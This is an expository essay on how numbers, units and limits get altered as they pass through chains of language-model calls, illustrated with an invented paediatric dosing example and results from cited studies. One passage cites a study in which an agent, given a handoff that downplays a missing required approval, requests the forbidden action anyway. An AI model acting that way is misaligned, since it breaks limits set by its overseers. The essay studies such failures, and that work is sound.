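# How numbers and limits change as they pass through chains of language-model calls

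## What can happen to a number between source and final report

Much work is now done by several large language models (programs that generate text) in sequence, or by one model called several times. For example, one call might extract facts from a document, a second condense them, a third draft a report, and a fourth place an order or fill in a form. Some numbers change along the way. A spending cap can lose the month it applied to, or a maximum dose can end up with the wrong unit. Research on these changes comes from work on text summarisation, on the extraction of measurements from scientific papers and, more recently, on teams of AI agents that pass messages to each other.

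### Language models and pipelines

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in its *Glossary* that a language model is first trained to predict the next word from the text before it. Later steps teach the model to follow instructions. The model works with tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, says in its help page *Understanding and counting tokens* that a token in English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word.

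A figure such as 0.15 can take up several tokens, which the model produces one after another, as it does with prose. When 0.15 appears in a summary, the model has generated it again with the source in its context, rather than copying it the way a spreadsheet formula copies the content of a cell. The digits usually come out right. But Anthropic warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at the setting that minimizes randomness, so a system that gets a figure right once may get it wrong another time.

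The context window is the amount of text a model can refer to while it generates, including its own answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of one million tokens, or roughly 700,000 English words, for the company's current models. A model has no access to input beyond the window, and even in a large window, accuracy and recall fall as it fills up. When an agent's working history outgrows the window, software can replace the history with a summary (compaction), and a number can change in that step too.

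A pipeline is a sequence of model calls in which later calls use what earlier ones wrote. Each call or agent's turn is a stage, and the message one stage passes to the next is a handoff. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* separates workflows, where code fixes the order of the calls in advance, from agents, where the model chooses its own next step. I use "pipeline" for both. In the simplest workflow, each call processes the output of the previous one. Developers accept the extra waiting time because each call has an easier job. They can also put a gate between two calls, which is a check that stops or corrects bad output before the next stage gets it.

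What happens to a number depends a great deal on what later stages can see. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, simulated a bank's compliance desk and traced whether a fact that one component discovered reached the component that had to act on it. In their three-stage pipeline, each later stage received the previous stage's summary but not the records behind it. Qwen2.5-32B lost 9 of 16 such facts in the pipeline, 22 of 26 when a coordinating agent delegated the work to subagents, and none of 16 when a single agent did everything. The model gpt-4.1-mini lost 1 of 30 in the pipeline and 1 of 18 with subagents. The samples are small, the models are well behind the strongest of late 2026, and the facts were of all kinds, so these loss rates should not be generalized far. The single agent's zero, however, holds for any model by construction, because that setup has no handoff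 in which to lose a fact.

### The quantity record

A number such as 0.15 means very little by itself. Its quantity record is everything that fixes its meaning: the value, unit, scale (such as thousands or millions), precision, what the figure measures, the period, the conditions under which it holds and, for a limit, its direction. A limit is a quantity that permits or forbids something, such as a maximum dose or a minimum balance.

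People who extract measurements from text have arrived at much the same list. Entrants in MeasEval, a 2021 research competition, had to identify units, measured entities, measured properties and qualifiers. *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026) explains that biomarker research needs these details because the fluid, assay, population and timing can all drastically change what a measurement means. The data model in *Multi-Source (Pre-)Training for Cross-Domain Measurement, Unit and Context Extraction* (2023), which builds on MeasEval, links each quantity to at most one measured entity and one measured property, but an entity can have any number of quantities. That asymmetry makes it easy to attach a real number to the wrong property. *Wiki-Quantities and Wiki-Measurements* (2025) describes how Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, can store lower and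 upper bounds with a value, as well as qualifiers for the measurement method, date and precision.

HL7's *Dosage*, part of a widely used standard for exchanging health data, has separate fields for the amount per dose, the rate and the timing. It has three more for the upper limits per administration, per period and per lifetime of the patient. The standard also includes HL7's *QuantityComparator* (2023), a list of codes for signs such as "less than" that determine how to read a value. Guidance from the NHS, the public health service in England, gives examples of two of the upper limits. A single dose of anagrelide should not exceed 2.5 mg. A 6 mg injection of sumatriptan can be repeated once after an hour, which makes the limit 12 mg per 24 hours. Entering that 12 mg in the field for a single administration would double the limit for one injection, even though the number was copied correctly.

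Not everyone accepts that a quantity has parts. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, a metric for unsupported content in summaries, treat quantities as atomic: a number either is in the source or is not, and "partially correct" has no meaning. This works for their own example, an acquisition price of $2.8 billion that a summary gives as $4.2 billion. It does not work for sumatriptan. (Their software does pair each number with a nearby noun phrase, but uses the pairing only to choose between several numerical matches.)

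### One dose limit, four stages

In an invented example, a drug's dosing sheet allows no more than 0.15 mg/kg per dose for patients under 50 kg and a flat maximum of 7.5 mg per dose for patients of 50 kg or more. It also gives a starting dose of 0.05 mg/kg and a minimum of 6 hours between doses. A pipeline has to set the maximum single dose for a child who weighs 14 kg.

The extraction stage reads the sheet and records the limit with its unit, direction and weight condition. The summary stage shortens this to one line. The writing stage works out the child's maximum, 0.15 × 14 = 2.1 mg, and puts it in a treatment note. The action stage enters 2.1 mg in the prescribing system.

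If the summary stage rounds 0.15 to 0.2, the writing stage multiplies 0.2 by 14 and gets 2.8 mg, and the action stage enters 2.8. The child may then receive a third more than the sheet allows. The last two stages made no mistakes, and they could not have detected the rounding because 0.15 no longer appears in their input.

An alteration is a change the task did not call for in any part of the quantity record. A single limit can undergo many alterations. Omitting a figure also counts as an alteration, at least when a later stage needed it.

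| Alteration | What the handoff contains | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong digit | no more than 0.25 mg/kg per dose | the child's ceiling is 3.5 mg |
| Unannounced rounding | no more than 0.2 mg/kg per dose | the ceiling is 2.8 mg |
| Wrong scale | no more than 1.5 mg/kg per dose | the ceiling is 21 mg |
| Changed unit | no more than 0.15 mg per pound per dose | the ceiling is about 4.6 mg |
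| Wrong period | no more than 0.15 mg/kg per day | 2.1 mg a day, where the sheet allows four doses, or 8.4 mg |
| Misattribution | starting dose 0.15 mg/kg | a first dose of 2.1 mg instead of 0.7 mg |
| Reversed limit | at least 0.15 mg/kg per dose | 2.1 mg is now the floor, and there is no ceiling |
| Softened limit | about 0.15 mg/kg per dose | 2.1 mg is now a target, and 2.3 mg looks fine |
| Dropped condition | no more than 0.15 mg/kg per dose, for all patients | no effect on the child; an adult of 80 kg may get 12 mg instead of 7.5 mg |
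| Invention | the correct limit, plus "no more than 5 mg in 24 hours" | a third full dose that day is blocked |
| Omission | no dose limit | the action stage has no ceiling to apply |

Misattribution and invention are easy to confuse. A misattributed number appears in the source, but the output attaches it to the wrong thing, period, run or statistic. An invented number has no basis in the source or in any calculation from it. Searching the source for the digits will catch an invented number but not a misattributed one.

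Human writers also get digits and scales wrong. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) sorts 234 corrections that the Japanese business newspaper *Nikkei* printed from 2020 to 2023, and 79 of them concerned numbers. It separates figures with the right number of digits but the wrong value from figures with the wrong number of digits. Writing "thousand" for "million" or 1.5 for 0.15 belongs in the second group.

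Rounding is harder to catch, because a model may treat a rounded number as correct. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), a study of misreported citations, describes a model checking whether a citing sentence matched its source. The model subtracted 1315 from 1593, got 278, and accepted the citation's figure of 300 as "a reasonable approximation". Better arithmetic would not have helped, because the model calculated the difference correctly and then applied a loose standard when comparing it with the citation.

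A limit can also weaken even when its subject is still mentioned. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reviewing agent that finds a required approval missing. The handoff still mentions the approval but describes it as a formality, and the next agent acknowledges the gap and requests the forbidden action anyway. The paper's constraints were approvals and permissions rather than quantities, but a numerical limit weakens in the same way when "no more than 0.15" becomes "about 0.15", which keeps the figure but no longer rules out exceeding it.

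*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement of dropped conditions. It graded short phrases that restrict the use of a fact, such as "for the scheduler only", after a handoff: 1 if preserved, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened and 0 if absent. In tests on GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B, the average score was about 0.80 when the handoff could be any length and about 0.57 when it was limited to 25 words. Times, names and decisions were kept almost intact under the same limit. A trailing phrase like "for patients under 50 kg" seems likely to be lost early too, but this is an extrapolation. The phrases in the experiment concerned privacy, and a weight condition might fare more like the times and names.

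Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) had annotators classify the errors in messages between agents in 824 execution logs from multi-agent systems. Distorted intermediate results, including unit mistakes, made up 36.8% of the errors. Missing details, such as a unit or a condition, made up 29.1%, confusion over which name or value referred to what made up 27.3%, and tasks given to an unsuited agent made up the remaining 6.8%. The categories cover words as well as numbers, and the percentages are shares of errors, so they don't measure how often messages contain errors. Still, a check for wrong values alone would probably miss a large part of the errors.

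### Changes that do no harm

A good summary changes some numbers. Katwe and colleagues accept that summaries may legitimately round, convert units or derive new values, and the dose example could involve all three. "150 micrograms per kg" is a correct conversion of 0.15 mg/kg. If the sheet reports a trial with 412 patients, a summary could say "roughly 400 patients", where "roughly" shows the reader that the number is rounded. The 2.1 mg dose for the child is a valid derivation, as is "at most four doses a day" from the 6-hour interval.

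Unlike the alterations, these changes let the reader of the handoff recover the original number or see that it is approximate. Someone who reads "150 micrograms per kg" can convert it back, and someone who reads "roughly 400" knows not to rely on the last two digits. But someone who reads "no more than 0.2 mg/kg" cannot tell that the original figure was 0.15.

Derived figures need more care than they usually get because they depend on more conditions than the figures they come from. The limit of 0.15 mg/kg applies to everyone under 50 kg, but the 2.1 mg maximum calculated from it applies only to a child who weighs 14 kg. If the next handoff contains only "maximum 2.1 mg per dose", a 7 kg infant can receive twice the permitted amount, even though the figure was correct when the pipeline produced it.

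### Why a limit forgives less than a description

If the sheet had reported 0.15 mg/kg as the average dose in a trial, rounding it to 0.2 would be sloppy and would slightly mislead readers about the trial. When 0.15 mg/kg is a limit, rounding it to 0.2 allows a dose of 2.8 mg for a 14 kg child who should get no more than 2.1 mg.

Part of the difference is that a limit separates allowed actions from forbidden ones, so a small error that crosses it has the same effect as a large one. In Li and Wang's bank simulation, the correct action flips when a holding company's ownership stake drops from 26% to 24%. If the limit is 25%, a handoff that gives 24.5% instead of 25.5% is off by about 4% and reverses the decision.

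The direction of rounding also matters. Rounding 0.15 mg/kg down to 0.1 mg/kg would limit the child to 1.4 mg, which rules out an overdose but may leave the illness undertreated. It is more cautious to round a maximum down and a minimum, such as the 6 hours between doses, up. Neither direction is more cautious for a number that only describes something, such as the size of a trial. A tolerance that treats errors above and below alike is therefore reasonable for a trial's size but poorly suited to a maximum dose.

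Damage to a limit can also stay hidden for a long time. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, studied models that translate written planning problems into mathematical formulas for a solver. One typical error turned "exactly two" into "at most two". If the best plan uses two anyway, both formulas lead to the same answer, and comparing answers won't reveal the error. For some models, up to 31.1% of the outputs whose final value matched the reference still contained an error of this general kind (a wrong objective, variable, constraint or piece of code). Similarly, the dropped weight condition in the table will go unnoticed on a children's ward and become visible only with a heavier patient, such as an 80 kg adult.

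### Counting what survived

The basic measures compare two sets of numbers, those in the source (S) and those in the output (O). Support is the share of output numbers that the source backs up, and survival is the share of source numbers that reach the output:

support = |O ∩ S| / |O|  survival = |O ∩ S| / |S|

Researchers often call these precision and recall. Both depend on what counts as a match. Under exact match, the output value and the source value must be equal after conversion to the same unit. Under a tolerance t, an output value o matches a source value s if |o − s| ≤ t × |s|.

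Suppose the dosing sheet holds eight numbers: the doses 0.05, 0.15 and 7.5, the 50 kg boundary, the 6 hours, the trial's 412 patients, the 31 of them who felt sick, and a maximum storage temperature of 25 °C. The final report reads: "Doses may reach 0.2 mg/kg, or 7.5 mg, at least 6 hours apart. The trial followed 400 patients for 14 days." Of its five numbers, the 7.5 and the 6 match exactly. The 400 is 2.9% below 412, so it passes with a tolerance of 5%, which Katwe and colleagues also chose. The 0.2 fails because it is 33% above 0.15, and the 14 days are invented.

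| Measure | Exact match | Within 5% | Whole record intact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Survival | 2 of 8 (25%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |

The 7.5 mg matches the source exactly in value, but the report omits the condition that it applies only from 50 kg upwards. A reader could think the 14 kg child may be given 7.5 mg, which is more than three and a half times the correct maximum. This is the most dangerous number in the report, yet it counts as correct under both of the usual counting methods. Only the 6 hours kept its value, unit and direction.

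Survival is hard to score because a good summary leaves things out on purpose. Someone setting a dose, for example, doesn't need the storage temperature. One way to handle this is to compare the output with a reference summary prepared beforehand. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) counts an item as omitted if the reference contains it and the output does not, and as invented if it appears in the output but in neither the source nor the reference. The missing storage temperature is therefore not an omission if the reference also leaves it out, and the missing 50 kg is one only if the person who wrote the reference included it.

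## What theory predicts about errors that accumulate

If each stage of a pipeline preserves a figure with probability p, the simplest prediction is that n stages preserve it with probability pⁿ. This product rule explains how every stage can look nearly perfect in tests while most finished reports contain a mistake.

### The product rule

If a report with 200 figures passes through five handoffs, and each handoff preserves 99.9% of the figures, a single figure survives all five with probability 0.999⁵, or 99.5%. The expected number of wrong figures is therefore 200 × 0.005, or about one. For the report to contain no errors, all 200 × 5 = 1,000 copies have to be right, which has a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

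| Figures preserved at each handoff | Expected wrong figures out of 200 | Chance that none is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 9.8 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.999% | 0.01 | 99% |

The rates in the lower rows are hard even to confirm. A developer who checks 3,000 copies and finds no errors can conclude with 95% confidence only that the stage gets at least 99.9% of copies right.

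The rule also counts only copied figures and leaves out figures calculated from them. If one stage alters the limit of 0.15 mg/kg and the next uses it to calculate doses for ten children, that one alteration makes eleven figures wrong, the limit and the ten doses.

### Where the product rule goes wrong

The 37% depends on errors being independent. Suppose the 200 figures sit in ten tables of 20, and the only possible error is that a handoff drops a table's heading "in thousands", with probability 0.001 per table. The expected number of wrong figures is still about one. But there are now only 50 chances for an error, so 95% of reports are clean, and most of the rest have 20 wrong figures. The average error rate alone doesn't show whether a pipeline fails this way or scatters single errors over most of its reports.

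The rule also treats all figures as equally difficult to copy. If 199 figures survive every handoff and one has an 80% chance of surviving each, the average survival rate per handoff is again 99.9%, but the difficult figure has only a 33% chance of surviving five handoffs. That figure could plausibly be a limit with a unit, a direction and a weight condition.

Stages also differ in difficulty. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, passed briefs of twelve invented facts through six model calls, each of which saw only the previous message. A strong model lost almost nothing, but a small one, Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost a lot. When the small model had to write the brief in a fixed JSON schema (a format with named fields), 80% of the facts were recoverable after the first call. The product rule then predicts 0.8⁶, or 26%, after the sixth. The measured figure was about 75%, because most of the loss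 occurred when the model put the prose into the schema, and little occurred when it passed the filled-in schema along. When the model wrote prose and was told to keep every number and name exact, 96% of the facts were recoverable after the first call. The rule predicts 79% after the sixth, and the measured figure was 82%. Applying the product rule to a measurement of one handoff can therefore be about right or off by a factor of three.

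Finally, pⁿ assumes that a wrong figure stays wrong. Zeng tested this by replacing a person's name with a false one after the third call of the small model. Three calls later, the false name was still there in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. But nothing else in the brief pointed to the right name, so no stage could correct it. With numbers, the rest of the handoff sometimes reveals an error. For example, a stage that checks the arithmetic can detect that "0.2 mg/kg" and "2.1 mg for a child of 14 kg" are inconsistent.

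Repair is easy to add to the model. Let e be the probability that a handoff spoils a correct figure and r the probability that it restores a wrong one. The share of correct figures then no longer falls towards zero but levels off at r / (r + e). With e = 0.001 and r = 0.1, that is 99%. Over five handoffs such repair hardly matters, since it cuts the expected number of wrong figures in the 200-figure report from 1.0 to 0.8. Over a hundred handoffs it cuts the number from 19 to 2. (Researchers have also fitted a four-state model of error survival to experiments.)

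### Rounding more than once

Repeated rounding causes errors that the product rule misses, because no stage makes a mistake. A stage that rounds 2.449 to two decimals correctly writes 2.45. The next stage rounds 2.45 to one decimal and, using the usual convention of rounding a final 5 up, correctly writes 2.5. Rounding 2.449 directly to one decimal gives 2.4. Scoring each stage against its own input would give p = 100%, so pⁿ would predict no loss.

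If the 2.449 is an account balance in millions of dollars and the contract requires at least 2.5 million, the account is $51,000 short and fails the test. After two roundings it passes. With this convention the error is always upward, and it affects one value in twenty when a figure is rounded to two decimals and then to one decimal. More steps make the error worse. Rounding 2.4446 one decimal at a time gives 2.445, then 2.45, then 2.5 and then 3, while rounding it directly to a whole number gives 2.

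Another convention rounds a final 5 to the nearest even digit. It turns 2.45 into 2.4, which is correct in this case, but it turns 2.549 into 2.55 and then 2.6, whereas rounding directly gives 2.5. Even a single rounding can mislead near a limit. If the maximum were 2.4, a value of 2.449 would exceed it, but rounding to 2.4 would hide that. The reliable order is to compare the unrounded value with the limit and then round.

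A gate that compares each handoff only with the previous one won't help much here. Rounding 2.449 to 2.45 changes it by 0.04%, and rounding 2.45 to 2.5 changes it by 2%, so a gate with a 5% tolerance accepts both. In the worst case, five handoffs could each raise a figure by the full 5%, for a total increase of 28%, without the gate rejecting any of them.

### What a later stage can know

Once a handoff has turned 0.15 into 0.2, a later stage that sees only the handoff cannot find its way back, however capable the model. The data processing inequality, a standard result of information theory, makes this precise. Let X be the source, M the message written from it, and Z whatever a later stage produces from M alone. Then

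I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; M)

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, a later stage cannot have more information about the source than the message contains. Suppose the original limit was equally likely to be any of the ten values from 0.15 to 0.24 in steps of 0.01, all of which round to 0.2. Rounding it removes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A later stage can only pick one of the ten values, with a one in ten chance of being right.

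Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, apply the inequality to the memory of AI systems. If A is the answer to some future question, the summary Z can contain no more information about A than the original text did. They add that whoever writes the summary doesn't know the question yet, so exact values, units and rejected options look unimportant and tend to be dropped first. They have an interest in this conclusion because they develop xmemory, a system that stores facts in fixed fields to avoid such losses, but the inequality holds regardless.

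The inequality sets an upper limit but doesn't require any loss, since a message that contains every figure exactly reaches equality. It applies only while the later stage has no other route to the source, such as a database lookup or re-grounding, which means showing that stage the original document again. Equality also doesn't guarantee that the reader gets the right number. If a handoff gives every amount in thousands without labeling the unit, no digits are lost, but a reader who takes the amounts as plain dollars will be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

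Under a related inequality, two different sources can, on average, only become harder to tell apart as the same process rewrites both, but this loss need not continue at a steady rate. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters rephrase single sentences 50 times. When the models always chose the most probable next token, the chains usually soon settled on one sentence or a short loop. For example, Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Random sampling of tokens delayed or prevented this settling.

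The experiment counted distinct sentences, so it doesn't show how numbers changed, but rounding to a fixed precision behaves the same way. Once 2.449 has become 2.5, further rounding to one decimal leaves it at 2.5. The loss stops there, whereas under the product rule it would continue forever.

### What a handoff costs the final decision

Not every lost bit matters. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, measure the loss by its effect on the decision at the end of the pipeline. Let Y be the right decision, H what the sender knew and M the message. An ideal reader assigns probabilities to the possible decisions and pays a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability given to the right one. Passing on M instead of H then raises the expected penalty by exactly

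I(Y; H | M)

which is the information about the right decision that the sender had and the message lacks. Suppose the last stage has to approve or refuse a dose of 2.5 mg for the 14 kg child. If the sheet's limit is equally likely to be 0.15 mg/kg (refuse) or 0.2 mg/kg (approve), and the handoff reads "0.2" in either case, the cost is one full bit. Dropping the storage temperature costs nothing.

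In a chain where each stage sees only the previous message, these losses add up. The loss at a stage can't be negative, so an extra relay never helps an ideal reader. But the loss can be zero, so an extra relay doesn't always hurt. A long pipeline can therefore do better than a short one if it keeps information the decision depends on that the short one loses.

The theorem assumes that the stages form no loops and that any randomness in the messages is unrelated to the right answer once the evidence is known. The paper's more general result, that no division of labour beats one decision maker with all the same evidence, also assumes that this decision maker is ideal. A real model may do better with a small task than with a large one, so the result doesn't show that a single real model will beat a pipeline. The paper also leaves open how large the terms are. Measuring them in a working pipeline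 would require the probabilities an ideal reader would assign, which nobody has.

Ao and colleagues compared the theory with an experiment on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. GPT-4.1-mini answered 90.7% correctly on its own, 41.2% in a relay of two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five. The overall decline fits the theorem, but guessing would score 25%, so missing information can't explain the whole fall. The messages or the final stage must have pushed some answers toward wrong options. The drop also doesn't follow pⁿ, since most of it occurs between one agent and two. The questions tested general knowledge and the model is an older one, so the percentages don't indicate how often a current pipeline would lose a dose.

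Rereading the same message at a gate cannot raise the best achievable performance, but new evidence can. In a small test by Ao and colleagues, language agents assigned limited resources to tasks in eight cases. A planner who saw only short reports got five right, as did a reviewer with the same reports. A reviewer who could request the full records got all eight right. Calculations showed that the decisions based on reports alone were already the best possible with those reports, so a cleverer reviewer would not have done better on average. Actual models do overlook things in their input, and a second reading can catch those, but it can't recover a condition that the handoff left out.

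### How short a summary can be

When an agent compacts its context, it hands a summary to itself. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) studies how short that summary can be if the agent still has to answer later questions. It shows that this is the same as an older problem called one-way communication, in which Alice holds some data and sends Bob a single message, and Bob has to answer a question Alice hasn't seen. For a given set of questions and a permitted error rate, the minimum size of the summary equals the minimum length of Alice's message.

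Suppose an agent must summarize 200 independent figures, each equally likely to be any of 1,000 values, and later be able to give any one of them exactly. The summary needs at least 200 × log₂ 1000, or about 2,000 bits. If the agent knew in advance which five figures it would need, 50 bits would be enough.

Assuming an ideal code and an agreed order that makes labels unnecessary, 2,000 bits is about 250 characters of ordinary text. Even with labels, 200 figures take up very little of a million-token window. Lack of space therefore rarely justifies losing a spending cap from the summary of a long session.

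The theorem covers a single compaction and assumes that the later question doesn't depend on what the summary contains. It doesn't account for computational limits, so a summary of the minimum size may exist that no language model can write or read. The lower limit itself holds regardless of computing power. How errors grow when an agent repeatedly compacts its own summaries is an open problem. A second compaction can't restore what the first one dropped, but the theory doesn't give a rate of loss.

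Tirmazi and colleagues also used the theorem to measure how far a commercial system was from the optimum. They put 15,000 web addresses into the context of Claude Opus 4.8, told Anthropic's compaction service that later questions would only be about whether a given address was on the list, and then asked 200 such questions in each of three runs. The error rates were 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5%, where guessing gives 50%. With the full list still in context, the error rate was 2%. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this task, would have been wrong about a third of the time at the same size.

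The summaries were only about 1,800 characters long and mostly described the kinds of addresses in the list. This was one model on one extreme task, and 15,000 addresses are much harder to keep than a handful of limits. But the model did replace exact items with a description of them, even after an explicit warning about what it would need.

### Errors across a series of tool calls

The remaining result appears to offer reassurance. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, study an agent that calls tools such as a database one after another. They give each answer a distortion between 0 and 1, add these up over T calls to get D(T), and prove that with probability at least 1 − η

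D(T) < E[D(T)] + √(2T(1 + γ) ln(1/η))

where E[D(T)] is the expected total and γ grows with the influence of earlier answers on later ones. The excess over the expected total grows only with the square root of T, and the paper concludes that errors do not grow exponentially. But the definition already guarantees that. A sum of T numbers that are each at most 1 can never exceed T.

The theorem leaves the expected total itself unmeasured, and that is the quantity a developer most wants to know. Its guarantee is also loose. With the paper's standard setting, in which influence falls by a factor of 0.7 per call, γ is about 17.8 in the worst case. For ten calls and 95% confidence, the square root then comes to 33.5, although the total distortion can't be more than 10. The square root doesn't drop below T until there are more than 112 calls, and the longest chains in the experiments had 60. (The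 paper's plots use a much smaller value of γ, which it derives from the assumed pattern of decay.)

In tests on Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, distortion rose almost linearly, by roughly 0.5 per call. This is weak evidence of how numbers change, because the software compared noun phrases in each answer with those in a reference answer that the model had generated at a low-randomness setting. The published search pattern accepts articles, adjectives and nouns but not numerals, so changing 0.15 to 0.25 may barely affect the score. The paper also reports that "semantic weighting" reduces distortion by 80%. This reduction comes from more lenient scoring, which gives more weight to general similarity of meaning and less to matching facts, and not from better answers.

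The advice to re-ground about every nine calls follows from the assumed factor of 0.7, since 0.7⁹ is the first power of 0.7 below 5%. That assumption is doubtful for numbers. A wrong limit that every stage copies faithfully has the same effect at the last stage as at the first, though the influence of a vague remark may well fade as a conversation moves on. Zeng's false name, which survived three further calls in at least 83% of chains, behaved much more like the copied limit. An agent should therefore look up a limit in the source just before acting on it, however many calls have passed.

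## Tests of a single step: copying, converting, comparing and inventing numbers

The product rule needs a value for p, the probability that one stage preserves a figure, but no single value fits every case. Models handle some numbers almost perfectly and get others wrong a third of the time, depending on the notation, the unit and the number the model would have predicted.

### How a model reads and writes digits

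Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* that modern models typically use the ten digits as their number tokens, though some have a token for every integer up to 999. With single-digit tokens, 14100 becomes five tokens. With three-digit tokens it becomes two, which are 141 and 00 if the tokenizer starts from the left, or 14 and 100 if it starts from the right. Research from 2024 found that even subtle differences in how numbers are split change how well a model calculates.

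Earlier researchers also tried changing the order in which models write digits, which matters because of carries. A model adding 4,996 and 7 from left to right has to write the 5 first, but that 5 depends on a carry from digits it hasn't written yet. From right to left, each digit depends only on the digits in its column and the carry from the previous column. Calculating a child's dose from 0.15 may involve carries, though copying 0.15 does not.

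Standard training also doesn't account for how far off a wrong number is, because the penalty depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct token. If the correct digit is 3 and the model gives it 90%, the penalty is the same whether the other 10% goes to 4 or to 9. Zuo and colleagues add a second penalty that grows with numerical distance. With their usual settings, the main part of that penalty is about eight times as large for the 9 as for the 4. Adding this penalty consistently improved accuracy in open models with 0.5 to 11 billion parameters, on tasks from arithmetic to reading charts.

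Training text also makes models more likely to write some digits than others. In many collections of real-world numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, a pattern called Benford's law. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) found a similar skew in a large collection of training text. It tested six small open models on arithmetic problems whose correct answers contained every digit equally often, and the models wrote too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of all digits instead of 10%, and the first wrong digit in an incorrect answer was even more likely to be small.

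Some of these errors were copying mistakes. One model, asked to solve an equation containing the number 14100, restated the equation with 14110. Llama-3.1-8B, asked to double the last term of a series ending in 2.95, 1.81, 8.26, used 1.81 as the last term.

Shao and colleagues looked for the source of the bias by reading off which digit the models favored after each layer. The preference for small digits appeared mainly in the last layers. It came from the feed-forward parts, which process each position separately, and hardly at all from attention, which brings in information from other positions. Switching off the 0.01% of feed-forward neurons that most favored the digit 1 turned the 14110 back into 14100. Across models and tasks, this corrected between 0.2% and 5% of all answers but made others wrong, so accuracy changed by only −1.4 to +1.3 percentage points. Digit bias therefore seems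 to cause some errors, but most of the errors in these tests must have had other causes.

### The same quantity in another notation

A model that understands a quantity should give the same answer whether a problem mentions 0.75 liters or 3/4 of a liter. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) tested this with 3,600 short word problems with exactly known answers, which a program generated from six templates. Another 5,000 prompts restated these problems with the numbers in a different form, with 1,000 prompts for each of five changes: decimals to fractions, integers to scientific notation, decimals to percentages, digits to words, and larger units to smaller ones, such as 2 m to 200 cm.

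All five systems were open models, compressed to use less memory. Three were versions of Qwen3.5, one with 4 billion parameters and two with 9 billion at different levels of compression (Q4 and Q8). The others were GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral Small 4, which has 119 billion parameters but uses only 6.5 billion at a time. Extended reasoning was set to low for GPT-OSS and off for the rest.

A program read the number and unit from the last line of each response. It accepted 1.494e4 but not the more common 1.494 × 10⁴, and the prompt hadn't told the models which form to use. Atta-Duncan therefore applied a fixed set of rewrites to the rejected answers, mainly converting the second form into the first, and scored them again.

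| System | Ordinary notation | Scientific, strict scoring | Scientific, after rewriting | Fractions | Smaller units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.3% | 34.7% | 98.5% | 91.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Q4 | 99.5% | 14.5% | 90.2% | 92.8% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Q8 | 99.5% | 22.6% | 88.6% | 91.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.6% | 1.7% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 96.9% | 0.5% | 99.6% | 87.4% | 69.9% |

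Mistral appeared to fail almost completely at scientific notation under strict scoring, but after rewriting it had the best score of the five. Most of the remaining Qwen errors in that column were responses that hit the length limit. Without those, the three Qwen systems scored 98.6% to 99.8%. The same mismatch could occur in a pipeline if one stage writes 1.494 × 10⁴ and the code that reads its output accepts only 1.494e4. The code would reject a correct figure, but the failure would be easy to notice.

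Mistral's unit errors are much harder to notice. It got 301 of the 1,000 smaller-unit problems wrong, and 265 of those answers were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. One problem asked for the total length in meters of 11 boards of 330 centimeters each. Mistral correctly calculated 3,630 centimeters but gave the answer as 3,630 meters. A gate that only checks for a number and a valid unit would let this answer through.

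Mistral's errors were concentrated in the two templates that multiplied a quantity, where it got 44.3% and 61% right, compared with 98% and 93.5% in the two that added or subtracted two quantities. Its typical response to a problem with smaller units was 11 tokens long, compared with 168 to 205 for the Qwen systems, and was usually too short to include a written conversion. That may explain part of the difference, though the experiment didn't test it.

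Mistral solved only 84.8% of problems correctly in every notation tested, compared with 98.1% for GPT-OSS. In a follow-up on 120 of the easier problems, Atta-Duncan asked for each answer in three notations and took the majority. The three answers disagreed in 122 of 1,200 cases, but the chosen answer was wrong in only one of those 122, so disagreement was a poor sign that the chosen answer was wrong.

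Even an identical prompt can produce a different number. Atta-Duncan repeated ten prompts with settings that always select the most probable token, and one of Mistral's answers changed from 33.79 to 33.7925. One known cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of its additions. A machine that keeps three significant digits gets 100 if it adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but 101 if it adds the two 0.4s first. The number and type of processors, and the number of requests they handle together, can change this order. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is selected, and the rest of the response may then differ too. The accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model varied by up to 9% between hardware configurations.

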